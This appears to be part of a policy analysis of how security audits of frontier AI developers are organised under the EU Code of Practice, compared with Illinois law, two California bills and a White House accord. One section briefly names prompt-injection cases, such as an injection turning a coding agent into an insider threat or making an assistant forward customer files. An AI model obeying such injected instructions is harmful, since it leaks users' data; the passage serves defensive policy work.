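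The shortage of qualified outsiders is a weaker reason for not requiring outside checks of security than of model behaviour. Few people know how to test whether a model would help build a weapon, but specialists have tested corporate networks for decades, and an ordinary security specialist can check passwords, encryption and access lists. Only some of the Code's controls, such as confidential computing and sandboxes for capable agents, need rarer skills. Yet the Code requires outside checks of model behaviour by default and outside checks of security only under certain conditions.

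An auditor's independence may be harder to ensure than its skill. The glossary requires an "independent external" party to have no financial dependence on the signatory, which should exclude a small firm that earns half its income from one laboratory. Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before joining a company they had audited, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

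Companies have a good reason to keep some security details secret, since a published list of servers without intrusion detection would show thieves where to attack. But the same secrecy means customers and investors can't tell a company that lacks intrusion detection on some servers from one that has none at all.

In a financial audit, the public sees an independent opinion on a company's accounts but not its invoices. A security auditor could similarly publish who did the review and when, what it covered, its assurance level and whether serious problems remained open, while the AI Office received the full report. Disclosing open problems could show thieves that an attack may be worthwhile, but a short delay for the company to fix them would mostly solve this. Measure 3.5 already sets a comparable limit. Signatories normally can't wait more than 30 business days before allowing publication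 of findings by people who evaluate models after release.

### Injection and agents

There is no agreed way to measure resistance to prompt injection or the security of an agent. If one company reports a score of 99% against a fixed list of attacks and another reports 80% against attackers who adapt, a buyer can't safely compare the two.

Appendix 4.5 concerns only mitigations that serve the Security Goal, so it would cover a prompt injection that turned a developer's own coding agent into an insider threat, but not one that made a customer's assistant forward files. The outside evaluators in Appendix 3.5 could test for the second attack, but only as part of evaluating a systemic risk.

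A standard could already fix the test conditions, such as the number of attempts and the agent's tools, so that an auditor could at least confirm that two companies had measured the same thing. Developers might object that it is too early for a standard test because the attacks change every month, which is a good reason not to fix the list of attacks.

Even a good test by the developer wouldn't show what permissions a product builder had given an agent. Someone would have to audit the builder too, and no instrument described here requires that.

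### Other ways to organise the checks

Several American proposals would give outsiders a bigger role than the EU Code does:

| Approach | Who checks | Against what | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The company; outsiders if internal expertise is inadequate; the AI Office | Security Goal and listed controls | Voluntary, with a binding duty behind it |
| Illinois | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | The act, including the developer's own framework | Binding |
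| SB 813 (California bill) | Private bodies approved by the state | Those bodies' standards | Voluntary for developers |
| AB 1405 (California bill) | Registered auditors | Doesn't itself order security audits | Would bind auditors |
| White House accord | An external auditor | Companies' internal controls | Voluntary |

Illinois has the strongest rule on who does the checking, since a developer can't avoid the audit by pointing to its expert staff. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so the auditor has little to test security against except the developer's own promises, however vague. The EU Code has a good list of controls but doesn't require anyone independent to check them.

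An early version of SB 813, from 2025, would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims in court. That would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but an equally strong one to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, also from 2025, addresses part of this problem with a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register is useful only if somebody hires the auditors on it, so the bill would work best alongside a law like the one in Illinois.

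In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord, promising internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The signatories include Meta, which rejected the EU Code. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* describes the accord as legally unenforceable, so a company that disliked its auditor's findings could stop the audits without breaking any law.

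*Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favour fast-changing industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, which they argue could deal with cybersecurity risks and avoid a "race to the bottom". The companies know their own systems best, and they can revise a practice much faster than a parliament can amend a law. A shared standard would also stop each company from citing a rival's weak security as a reason to lower its own.

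The companies that know most about security controls also pay for them, and most kept their security promises vague when they wrote their own frameworks. Industry experts could reasonably write the technical parts of a standard, such as how to test a sandbox, while regulators decide which attackers a developer must withstand and who checks that it can.

When the EU replaces the Code with a harmonised standard, it will have to decide whether to keep the condition about "internal expertise". Under the Code, the AI Office can still object if a signatory relies only on its own review. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law, so if the standard keeps the condition, the AI Office will find it much harder to insist on an outside review.
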